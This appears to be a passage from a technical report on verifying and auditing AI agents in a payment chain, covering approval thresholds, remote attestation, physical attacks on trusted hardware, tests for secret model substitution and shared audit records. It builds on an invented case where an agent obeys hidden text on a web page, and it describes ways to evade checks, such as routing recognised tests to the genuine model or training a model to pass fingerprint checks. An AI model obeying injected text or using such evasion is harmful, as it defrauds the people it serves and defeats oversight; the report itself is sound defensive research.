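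AP2 would not yet fit the purchasing firm's system well. Version 0.2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, and the documentation lists bank transfers as future work. If AP2 covered both, the supplier would sign the basket. If the basket included an account number, which AP2 does not require, D's agent could compare it with the one from B. The companies would also have to agree whose signature proves the buyer's consent. The signature could come from a credential that an outside issuer gave the buyer, or from an agent company on an approved list.

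### Human approval above a threshold

Reid and colleagues recommend that a person approve consequential actions, such as purchases above a certain value. Requiring approval slows the system and risks the careless approvals that NIST warns about. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests each reviewer handles, and occasionally inserting a known bad request to see whether the reviewer catches it.

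A threshold for single payments is also easy to avoid. If the firm required approval only above 10,000 euros, a thief could take the 200,000 euros in twenty payments of 10,000. The firm needs a limit on the total as well. AP2 has such a limit for repeated payments, but someone has to track the agent's total spending, and a recipient checking a token offline can't do that alone.

When the approver and the payment agent belong to different companies, Reece would put the need for approval into the token itself, so that no agent in between can remove it. The approval would cover one exact action, including its details and the client it is for, and could be used only once. A recipient that did not recognise the requirement would have to refuse the action.

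Even then, a signed approval shows what the system submitted to the approver, but not what the approver noticed. An employee who saw only the supplier's name and "200,000 euros" would probably have approved the theft. The approval screen should show the old and new account numbers side by side.

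## Proving which software and model produced an output

B can change its model without telling anyone and keep the same contract, login token and TLS certificate. Zou and colleagues point out that even the certificate doesn't identify the code an agent runs.

Remote attestation gives the purchasing firm evidence that changes when B's software changes. B's server measures the software it loads, and its processor signs the measurement. The firm compares the measurement with what B promised before acting on B's answer.

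### The roles in remote attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the standard roles. The IETF published their document as RFC 9334.

| Role | What it does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | B's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence | The maker of the server's processor |
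| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should give | B, or an auditor that has read B's code |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A service the firm chooses, or the firm's own software |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The purchasing firm |

A typical check goes like this.

1. When B's server starts, built-in code computes the hash of the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one, and so on up to the agent.
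2. The firm sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the nonce with a secret key that the agent's software cannot read.
4. The verifier confirms that the signature traces back to the processor's maker and that the nonce is the right one. It then compares the hashes with the reference values.
5. The firm accepts or refuses the answer under its own rules.

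The last step is separate because Birkholz and colleagues define trustworthiness as a quality of the machine and trust as a choice. The firm might refuse a server whose software is genuine but out of date. It should also ask where the reference values came from. If B supplied them and has shown nobody its code, a match proves only that B ran the software it said it would run, not what that software does. The match would be stronger evidence if an auditor had read the code, or if a build record linked the hash to public source code.

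B can deliver the evidence in two ways. In the passport model, B sends its evidence to a verifier and shows the signed result to all its customers. In the background-check model, B gives the evidence to the firm, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model takes less work for a vendor with thousands of customers. The background-check model is better suited to a payment of 200,000 euros, because the firm picks the verifier and can demand new evidence on the spot.

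### Fresh evidence from the right machine

Without a nonce, B could record its server's evidence on Monday, replace the model on Tuesday and send Monday's evidence with Tuesday's answers, and the signature would still be valid. A nonce makes the old evidence fail because the processor must have signed after the firm chose the number.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement may be old. A server that measured its software at startup in March can sign that same measurement in June with a new nonce, and the hashes won't reflect anything that changed in between. The firm should therefore require B's server to measure again whenever it loads new weights or instructions. Timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments lack a reliable clock.

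There is also a way to cheat with perfectly fresh evidence. B could keep one server with the declared model and pass every nonce to it, while a second server with a weaker model writes the answers. To prevent this, the program inside the attested server creates its own pair of keys, and the processor includes a hash of the public key in what it signs:

evidence = Sign(processor's key: measurements, nonce, H(public key))

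signed answer = Sign(matching private key: request, answer)

The firm accepts an answer only if it can verify the answer's signature with the public key in the evidence. The private key must never leave the attested program, or the second server could also sign answers with it.

### Protected processors and graphics chips

Attestation is of little use if the server's owner can alter the program after the processor has measured it. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. It is a protected area of a processor that can report, under a signature, what code it loaded. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The server's owner can start and stop the virtual machine but should not be able to read it. The industry calls this confidential computing.

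Language models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts their link to the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a joint check in which the processor and the GPU each supply signed evidence. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted link only after the evidence passes.

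Asad and Grunseid ran models on the same B200 server with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, but standard software with unsuitable settings lost 30% to 40%. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27% on the newer B300 (*The Serialized Bridge*, 2026). Most of the loss came from moving data between the processor and the GPU, and the GPU calculated almost exactly as fast as without the protection. In one test, changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss. For older hardware, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

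Both benchmarks come from companies with an interest in the technology, Confidential.ai and Phala, and most of the B300 figures are from single runs. Still, a vendor could charge customers who want proof for even a 27% overhead, so B could not easily argue that attestation is too slow.

Very large models are harder to verify because they run on several GPUs at once, with switches passing data between them. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify the processor and the GPUs but not the switch-control software, which the server's owner runs.

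### What to measure in an agent

A startup measurement that covers only the operating system would leave out most of what determines an agent's behaviour, so B's server would need to measure the rest too.

| Part | What to measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | The harness and guardrails, before they start | A fault in the approved code |
| Weights | Every weights file, before the model loads | A backdoor in the declared weights |
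| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | The full text, and again after each change | Instructions that arrive later, in a web page or a message |
| Tools on B's own server | Their code and definitions | False data that the tools read |
| Remote tools, such as C's | The address and the definition | A change to the program behind the address |

The processor normally measures only the surrounding code, which then hashes the weights and rejects any files that don't match. The firm therefore needs evidence about the code first, because unmeasured code could report any hash.

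B can prove that its system prompt and weights haven't changed without revealing them, because the firm needs only their hashes. C would have to attest the server that runs its tool, and B's agent would have to check that evidence or pass it on.

If B rents its model, the evidence from B's server ends at the request to the model provider. Either the provider must attest its own servers, or B needs some other way to prove which replies it received.

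### VET and proofs of web sessions

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for proving which software and model produced an agent's output when whoever runs the agent may be dishonest. VET stands for "verifiable execution traces". The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

VET gives each agent an identity document that lists its model, its tools and a way of checking each one. The hash of this document is the agent's ID, so an agent with a different model has a different ID. Every output comes with proofs of the steps that led to it. A verifier accepts the output only if each proof passes and the steps fit together into one consistent record. Different steps can use different kinds of proof, but the combined proof is only as secure as the weakest kind used.

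For a rented model, Grigor and colleagues favour what they call web proofs. Either side of an ordinary TLS session could forge a recording of it, so a web proof adds a third party, the notary.

1. B's server and the notary open a connection to the model provider together. Neither can complete it alone, and the provider doesn't have to change anything.
2. B's server sends its request and reads the reply. The notary never sees the readable text.
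3. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation, which, like a hash, fixes the content without revealing it.
4. B shows the firm the relevant parts and hides the rest, such as its API key. The firm checks the notary's signature, the provider's identity and whether the request has the form that the identity document prescribes.

A simpler option is a proxy that runs inside a trusted execution environment, passes messages to the provider and attests to what it passed. The proxy is faster but handles the messages unencrypted, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as market prices.

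They timed both methods on five models with short requests and replies. The table gives the average seconds per message.

| Model | Direct | Through a proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
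| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Grigor and colleagues say web proofs typically cost less than three times as much as a direct call. This is true of the first message, but by the 32nd the cost had passed that level for four of the five models. Each request repeats the whole conversation, so the notary has more to process each time. Summarising the older messages would limit this growth. The amount of data a notary can handle could also be a problem for B. The researchers' own notaries allowed 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, and a research agent that sends several long web pages to its model could exceed that.

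They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which used a proxy for public market data and web proofs for its model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when it used a proxy for the model too. That would be too slow for rapid trading, but the delay hardly matters when a firm is paying a supplier.

A dishonest host can still cheat. B could ask the model the same question ten times and show the firm only the answer it liked best. It could also reuse an old proof, since VET does not guarantee freshness. The firm could make this harder by requiring a nonce in the request to the model. A notary that colluded with B could help it forge a conversation. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's job among independent organisations, or running the notary in a trusted execution environment. With the second option, a 32-message session took about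 12% longer.

VET also assumes that the model provider is honest. A web proof can show that the provider's service returned a certain reply under a certain model name, but the provider could have used a different model behind that name.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

In principle, zero-knowledge proofs can close that gap without special hardware or a notary. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, then supplies a proof with each answer that those weights produced that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the method could work for closed models.

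Proofs are difficult to make for large models because the computation required grows with the size of the model. Grigor and colleagues report that proving one output takes about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters. As of December 2025, they put the practical limit at models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. They call proofs for large models "prohibitively expensive".

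They estimate that a proof generally takes 100 to 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. At those rates, an answer that took two seconds to produce would take between three minutes and five and a half hours to prove. A firm might wait three minutes before a large payment, but the provider would still have to pay for a hundred times the computing. For now, these proofs suit small models and simple tools.

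Alternatively, several independent parties can repeat the computation and compare results. This needs no proof, but each party must have the weights and get exactly the same output from the same input, which is difficult with language models.

| Method | Whom the firm must trust | Extra cost | Can it cover a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested processor and GPU | The chip makers, and anyone with physical access to the server | About 1% to 27% of throughput, more with poor settings | Yes, if the model provider takes part |
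| Attested proxy | The chip maker, anyone with physical access to the proxy, and the model provider | Up to about 20% more time | It proves only what the provider's service replied |
| Web proof | The notary and the model provider | About 15% to 80% more time at first, and up to eight times the direct time in long conversations | It proves only what the provider's service replied |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody beyond the mathematics and the software that checks the proof | 100 to 10,000 times the computation | Yes in principle, but not at the size of today's leading models |
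| Repeating the computation | A majority of the parties that repeat it | One full computation for each party | Not unless the provider shares its weights |

Attested hardware is the only method in the table that can check, with tolerable overhead, what a large model provider actually ran. However, it is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the hardware.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

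In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke the protection of these processors with cheap equipment.

| Attack | Published | What fell | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 30 September 2025 | The protection of memory under Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Attestation under Intel's SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Attestation under Intel's SGX and TDX, the secrecy of keys under AMD's SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's GPU attestation | Under $1,000 |

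SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the WireTap team extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes. Attacks of this kind require physical access to the server. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment cost about $170,000, which made such attacks easy to dismiss.

The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) did the most damage because it works on current servers. The researchers took an attestation key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status and could then sign any measurement they liked for unprotected software. SecurityWeek explains that the attack also defeated GPU attestation because Nvidia's system relies on the processor's protected virtual machine. The researchers passed Nvidia's checks while running unprotected programs, and they presented GPU evidence from a different computer as their own. A firm should therefore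 check that the evidence ties the GPU to the same session as the processor, though this check also fails if an attacker can forge the processor's evidence.

The chip makers did not promise a fix. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, Nvidia learned of TEE.fail in June 2025, acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot correct the weakness in its current processors, so the weakness will probably last as long as those processors stay in use.

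"Out of scope" is a reasonable answer for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider and wants protection from hackers or other customers, but a poor one for the purchasing firm, which wants proof against B. If B owns the server, it has the physical access it needs. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, warns that the attack leaves no trace, so an investigator might find nothing.

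The firm is much better protected if B rents its server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on this hardware, describes the armed guards and biometric locks at the largest data centres. Tampering there would probably involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. B would find this very difficult, though a dishonest cloud employee or a government could still do it.

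The firm then needs proof that the server is in such a data centre. Birkholz and colleagues noted in 2023 that a verifier may want to accept only specific devices in secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of the hardware have begun to check a server's location or keep lists of approved processors. Intel has designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor.

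### Who offers attested inference

For attested inference, the large cloud companies sell mainly the hardware. A vendor like B still has to install a model, publish the reference values and tie its answers to the evidence.

| Provider | What it offers | Does the evidence show whose data centre it came from? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Confidential virtual machines, including some with Nvidia H100 GPUs | Not for the virtual machines themselves, but yes for Confidential Space, a service for packaged programs |
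| Microsoft Azure | Confidential virtual machines | Yes, but the processor measures Microsoft's own software layer, and customers cannot confirm that it matches the published code |
| Amazon Web Services | Nitro Enclaves | Yes, under Amazon's signature, but without memory encryption |
| Phala | dstack, software for running programs on protected hardware | It depends on where the customer runs it |

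*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested models on a single H100 in the cloud, so a vendor could run at least the smaller open models this way. The details about evidence come from the Ritual employee's assessment, which also reports that Google was working on a way to tie its evidence to its own data centres. Until that is ready, B could run Google's published startup software on a server in its own office and produce evidence that looks the same as Google's.

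With a closed model, only the provider can attest the servers that run it. Grigor and colleagues consider the changes this requires usually infeasible for large services. The firm should not assume that B's model provider offers attestation unless the contract promises it, and a web proof may be the most that B can supply.

### The model swap and the hidden text

Suppose B runs an open-weight model on an attested cloud server and has given the firm the hash of its weights. B then switches to a weaker model without telling anyone. The surrounding code either doesn't load the new weights or reports a hash that doesn't match. If B changes the code to hide this, the code's own hash won't match. The firm's software rejects any answer with a mismatched hash, so the new bank details never reach D's payment agent.

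If B rents its model, a web proof would expose the switch if B had to request a different model by name. If the provider switched models but kept the old name, the web proof would still pass. Statistical tests of the answers might raise suspicion, but only attestation by the provider could prove what it ran.

Like the earlier checks, attestation would not have prevented the loss if the declared model had obeyed the hidden text on the web page. Every measurement would have matched, and the firm could have proved only that the approved agent gave it the thief's account number.

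A tampered lookup tool would also go unnoticed if only B's server were attested. Attestation by C would expose a change to the tool's program, but not a false record in the database it reads.

Even so, a valid attestation would shorten the investigation, because the firm could set aside the possibility of a secret model change and focus on what the agent had read. Each signed answer from B's attested code could also include hashes of C's response and of every web page the agent read. Anyone with a copy of a page could then show that the agent had received exactly that text.

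## Testing from outside which model is answering

Substituting a smaller model for the promised one lowers running costs, and customers can rarely detect the switch from a single answer. B might do this to the purchasing firm, or B's model provider might do it to B. If neither offers attestation, testers must rely on statistical evidence. They send many requests and check whether the answers as a group look like those of the promised model.

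Most of these tests start from the null hypothesis that the service is honest, and reject it if an honest service would be very unlikely to give the answers received. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest service, and its power is how often it catches a substitution. The tester needs a reference, usually the genuine model running on the tester's own computer or at the official provider.

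### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way to check whether two sets of data come from the same source.

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts, such as requests to continue a passage from Wikipedia.
2. It collects about ten answers to each prompt from the reference and ten from the service, with the same settings.
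3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions where the text matches.
4. It then computes a distance: average similarity within the reference's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, this should be close to zero.
5. The software shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recomputes the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the service fails, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

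In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. It nearly always caught a swap to an unrelated model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. They found that the outputs of 11 services differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published.

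A provider can weaken this test by substituting only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with genuine ones. When 20% came from the compressed model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate.

Simpler questions make the comparison cheaper. When asked to pick a random number or a colour from a list, models tend to choose some options more often than others, and these options differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked five such questions 50 times each and compared the choices with stored answers from the genuine model. They tried every pairing of 16 models. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than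 five cents. The substitutions they tested were complete, which is the easiest kind to detect.

### Checking token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Some services return these probabilities. Cai and colleagues found them to be the strongest evidence of which model is answering that is available from software alone, but a provider can withhold them, and they vary slightly with the hardware.

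*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses log probabilities to monitor one service over time. The test requests a single token, repeats the request later and compares the average log probabilities. It can detect a change as small as a single step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it cannot identify what changed.

A tester with the claimed model's weights can manage without the service's probabilities. Mei, Tian and colleagues, in *API-TAIL* (2026), run the claimed model themselves and calculate how surprising it finds each answer:

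z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer's surprise is the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with the genuine model's counts under 16 to 19 ordinary settings. The tester needs the model's weights, so the test doesn't work for closed models.

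### Asking identifying questions

Asking a model which model it is isn't much use. Cai and colleagues found that models usually named only their family and developer, and correctly gave their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually misled the tester.

Questions about obscure facts work better. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about numbers that the genuine model can only just recall, and keeps those it answers consistently. A wrong answer is also useful if the genuine model repeats it and other models don't. Across 16 models, the test detected all 155 cases where a model in the same or a lower price class had replaced the genuine one, with no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution.

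Fang and colleagues also tested their method with role instructions, different settings and retrieved documents, which an agent might use. It detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without a substitution, whereas the two-sample test wrongly flagged 29 of those 30. They were comparing their own method with others, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Still, the result suggests that a test designed for a model alone can fail badly on an agent.

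### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

Those tests rely on a model's natural habits, which researchers call its fingerprint. *AdaptPrint* (2026) explains that a watermark is usually a mark someone has added deliberately. For example, a model's owner can train it to give a secret reply to a secret phrase (often called a planted fingerprint) or make it favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect.

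The null hypothesis in a watermark test is that the model has no watermark. If an unmarked model would give the watermark's secret reply once in 1,000 attempts, a one-attempt test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But the model's owner has to plant the watermark in advance and let the tester check for it. Cai and colleagues also warn that a company may put the same watermark on several models, in which case the test can't reveal a switch from an expensive model to a cheaper one.

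| Method | Null hypothesis | False-alarm rate | Size of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | The service and the reference give the same mix of answers | Set at 5% in simulations and 1% for the commercial services | About 250 requests |
| Choice questions | Both choose each option equally often | Set at 5% | 250 requests |
| Token probabilities (*API-TAIL*) | The claimed model wrote every answer, under some ordinary setting | Set at 5%; at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest services | 200 requests |
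| Obscure facts | The service departs from the stored answers no more often than the genuine model does | Set at 5%; none in 16 honest trials | 105 to 681 questions |
| Planted mark | The mark is absent | The chance that an unmarked model shows the mark | Possibly one request, if the secret reply is hard to guess |

### When only 5% of requests go to a cheaper model

Suppose B sends a random 5% of its requests to a cheaper model. The chance that none of n requests goes to that model is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The firm therefore needs to send 59 requests to have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from the cheaper model.

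The 59 answers would contain about three from the cheaper model, but the tester might not notice them because they might look normal. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) therefore count "tells", answers that the genuine model would rarely give. If a share q of the cheaper model's answers are tells, the chance of seeing at least one in n answers is 1 − (1 − 0.05q)ⁿ.

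| Share of the cheaper model's answers that are tells | Requests for a 95% chance of at least one tell |
|---|---|
| All | 59 |
| Half | 119 |
| One in ten | 598 |

Even these numbers hold only if the genuine model never produces a tell. If 1% of its answers are tells, an honest B would produce at least one in 119 requests about 70% of the time, so the firm would have to look for an unusually high number of tells rather than a single one. If half the cheaper model's answers were tells, the firm would need roughly 400 requests for 95% power with a 5% false-alarm rate.

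In practice, the power depends heavily on which model is substituted. Mei and colleagues measured the following in *API-TAIL*, with Qwen3.8-27B as the claimed model and 200 requests sent with a typical user's settings.

| Substitute | Power at 5% substitution | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
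| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model, so how a company runs a model can matter as much as which model it is.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that about 64 requests were enough to detect 5% substitution in a typical pair of models. That figure is based on how well the scores separated honest from dishonest services, not on a test with a fixed false-alarm rate. Their practical test used 80 requests and detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. It excluded 54 of the 272 model pairs as too hard to tell apart.

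### Studies of resellers

Some of the clearest signs of substitution come from unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models without disclosing where they get them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 services from three of the resellers in late 2025, using LLMmap, a program that compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised.

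Some of the 11 could be false alarms. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried LLMmap on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, it would raise about one false alarm in 24 services. But Fang and colleagues found that it flagged 5 of 16 honest services, which would mean seven or eight in 24. LLMmap matched two resellers' "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small would almost certainly do much worse, so LLMmap probably identified the wrong model. The evidence is stronger against one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini", which failed both the fingerprint check and the two-sample test and did much worse at mathematics.

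Even the right model can perform worse through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%. The resellers may have cut the model's thinking time to save money.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 services on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on only one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, so paying more may help on some platforms but is no guarantee.

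These rates probably don't apply to vendors like B. Of the 17 unofficial resellers, 15 belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four have since closed. However, if B buys its model through a reseller, the reseller could supply a different model without B knowing.

### What defeats the tests

A dishonest provider that recognises a test can send it to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. Asking for a random number 250 times is easy to recognise. The obscure-fact questions are harder to spot because a tester can keep writing new ones and phrase them like ordinary requests. However, Fang and colleagues don't claim that their method is secure against a provider that recognises all of these questions. The firm should send its tests through its normal account, spread out among real jobs.

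Small changes to a model are hard to detect and interpret. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish a model's answers from those of its compressed version, and it was right about half the time, the same as guessing. With a more sensitive test, Zhang, Zhang and Qin could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of companies even though they all ran the same open model, because their compression and software differed. Whether compression counts as substitution depends on what the vendor promised, so the firm's contract should specify which versions are acceptable.

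An honest service can fail the test if the model's developer releases a new version under the same name without announcing it, because the service's answers may no longer match older reference answers. Collecting new reference answers on the day of the test avoids this problem for a bare model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression and new standing instructions among the changes that a customer might notice without knowing the cause.

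A cheaper model can also learn to imitate a better one by training on its outputs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a good enough imitation could pass both of their tests, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a study that trained a weaker model specifically to pass fingerprint checks. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model taking over in the middle of a conversation can pick up the earlier model's identifying habits from the text already there, without any training. A dishonest reseller could therefore start each conversation with the genuine model and switch later, so tests should cover long conversations as well as first answers.

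Some tests also work less well on new cases than on the ones used to design them. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint that was perfect during development but recognised only half of the matching pairs in a later trial. A tester should set the pass mark before seeing the vendor's answers.

### What a failed test supports

The firm would find this harder than most of these researchers did, because it can reach B's model only through B's agent, which adds its own instructions and tools. In *API-TAIL*, one service that added standing instructions failed 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones, although the researchers had no evidence that it had substituted another model. The firm would do better to compare the agent's answers with ones it saved when it approved the agent, as it would for a remote tool. B could test its model provider more directly,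 so the firm could ask B to do so regularly and share the results.

If B had switched entirely to a weaker model, the firm might well have detected the switch with a comparison like this for a few dollars, provided it ran the comparison between the switch and the theft. The firm could not tell from a failed comparison alone whether the cause was a new model, new instructions or a change in C's tool.

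Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If B were honest, a firm that tested it weekly, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating a failed test with new questions helps, since an honest service would fail two independent tests in a row only 0.25% of the time.

After two failures, the firm has good grounds to ask B which model it used and to ask for the model provider's invoices and request logs. If those show that B used a cheaper model, the firm may have a contract claim because B did not supply what it sold. The firm would not have to prove that the substitution caused the theft, because the claim concerns the service as a whole.

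Linking the substitution to the false bank details is much harder. If the tests showed that a random 5% of B's requests went to a cheaper model, the chance that the cheaper model wrote that message would be only 5% without other evidence. Even if the cheaper model did write it, the genuine model might also have followed the hidden text on the web page. The tests can't show whether B, a reseller or the model provider made the switch, so the firm would need each company's records for that request.

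## Keeping records that hold up in a dispute

The purchasing firm, B, C and D probably each have some record of the request that ended in the theft, but the records are hard to match. The firm filed the request as order 5512, B's system gave it a job number, and C's server recorded only the time and B's address. If B calls C's tool hundreds of times a minute and the two companies' clocks differ by a few seconds, nobody can tell which of C's entries belongs to order 5512. D's log may show only that D paid 200,000 euros, with no link to whoever changed the account number.

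The companies under suspicion also wrote these logs, and the owner of an ordinary log can edit it. B could delete a web page from its log and blame C, or C could correct a false entry and blame B. An outsider comparing the two logs would have no good reason to believe either.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a remedy for both problems. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF, and this version is dated 7 September 2026. In one of its examples, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The customer's own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's could be at fault, and without linked records the customer doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

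### Four types of record

The draft has four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction record | Prompts, model answers, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | The client's order, and B's answer to the ordering agent |
| Action record | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | B's agent calls C's tool, and D's agent sends the payment |
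| Delegation record | Who gave authority to whom, for what and until when | The ordering agent lets B's agent look up one supplier for an hour |
| Authorisation transition record | A change in a permission, with the old state, the new state and the cause | Someone at the firm changes the ordering agent's spending limit |

Authorisation transition records, read in order, show what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. In the earlier example of the server purchase, they would show whether the company lowered its limit to 10,000 dollars before or after its agent agreed to the price.

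Every record includes a trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole job, and a parent identifier, which names the event that led to the one recorded. The companies send both with each request, in an HTTP header or an access token. D's record of the payment might look like this, though the field names in the draft are only placeholders.

```
{
  "event_id": "act-906",
  "trace_id": "order-5512",
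  "parent_id": "del-905",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-21T14:14:08Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "D-payment-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "client-83" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "bank.example",
    "operation": "send_payment"
  },
  "delegation_chain":
    ["client-83", "firm-ordering-agent", "D-payment-agent"]
}
```

An investigator can follow the parent identifiers back from the payment to the client's order. Many companies already pass trace identifiers between their own programs using W3C's Trace Context standard. Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend it to include who is acting, on whose behalf and with what permission.

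The method depends on every company passing the identifiers on, because no central service matches the records. If B's agent started a new trace when it called C's tool, C's records would not be linked to the order.

The sample record also leaves out the account number, which is the detail the firm most needs. Kühlewind and Birkholz want to let records refer to a tool's output by its hash. The firm should ask for payment details to be recorded the same way, so it can later check which account number D's agent received.

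### Who writes the records and who keeps them

Under the draft, a tool or service records each request as it arrived, without relying on the agent's account. D's record would therefore contain the instruction D received, even if the ordering agent's log contained a different one.

The draft is inconsistent about who writes the action records. In one passage, the agent generates them and services keep separate "service records". In another, they come from the boundary where the action took effect, which suggests that the service writes them. The firm should ask for a record from each side. If B and C both recorded the same response from C's tool, and neither stood to gain from the other's version, the firm could be fairly confident that the tool had returned it.

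An auditing service then puts the records into a common form, signs them and enters them in a transparency log. Kühlewind and Birkholz require this service to be independent of the companies it records. An agent's own records can be useful to its developer, but they cannot settle a dispute with an outsider.

In a cheaper arrangement that needs no outside service, each company runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the store of whichever company its agent is dealing with. The firm would then receive B's records during the job, before anyone knew there would be a dispute. But C's records would go to B, not the firm, so the firm would still depend on B for evidence about C. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in the companies than an independent store does.

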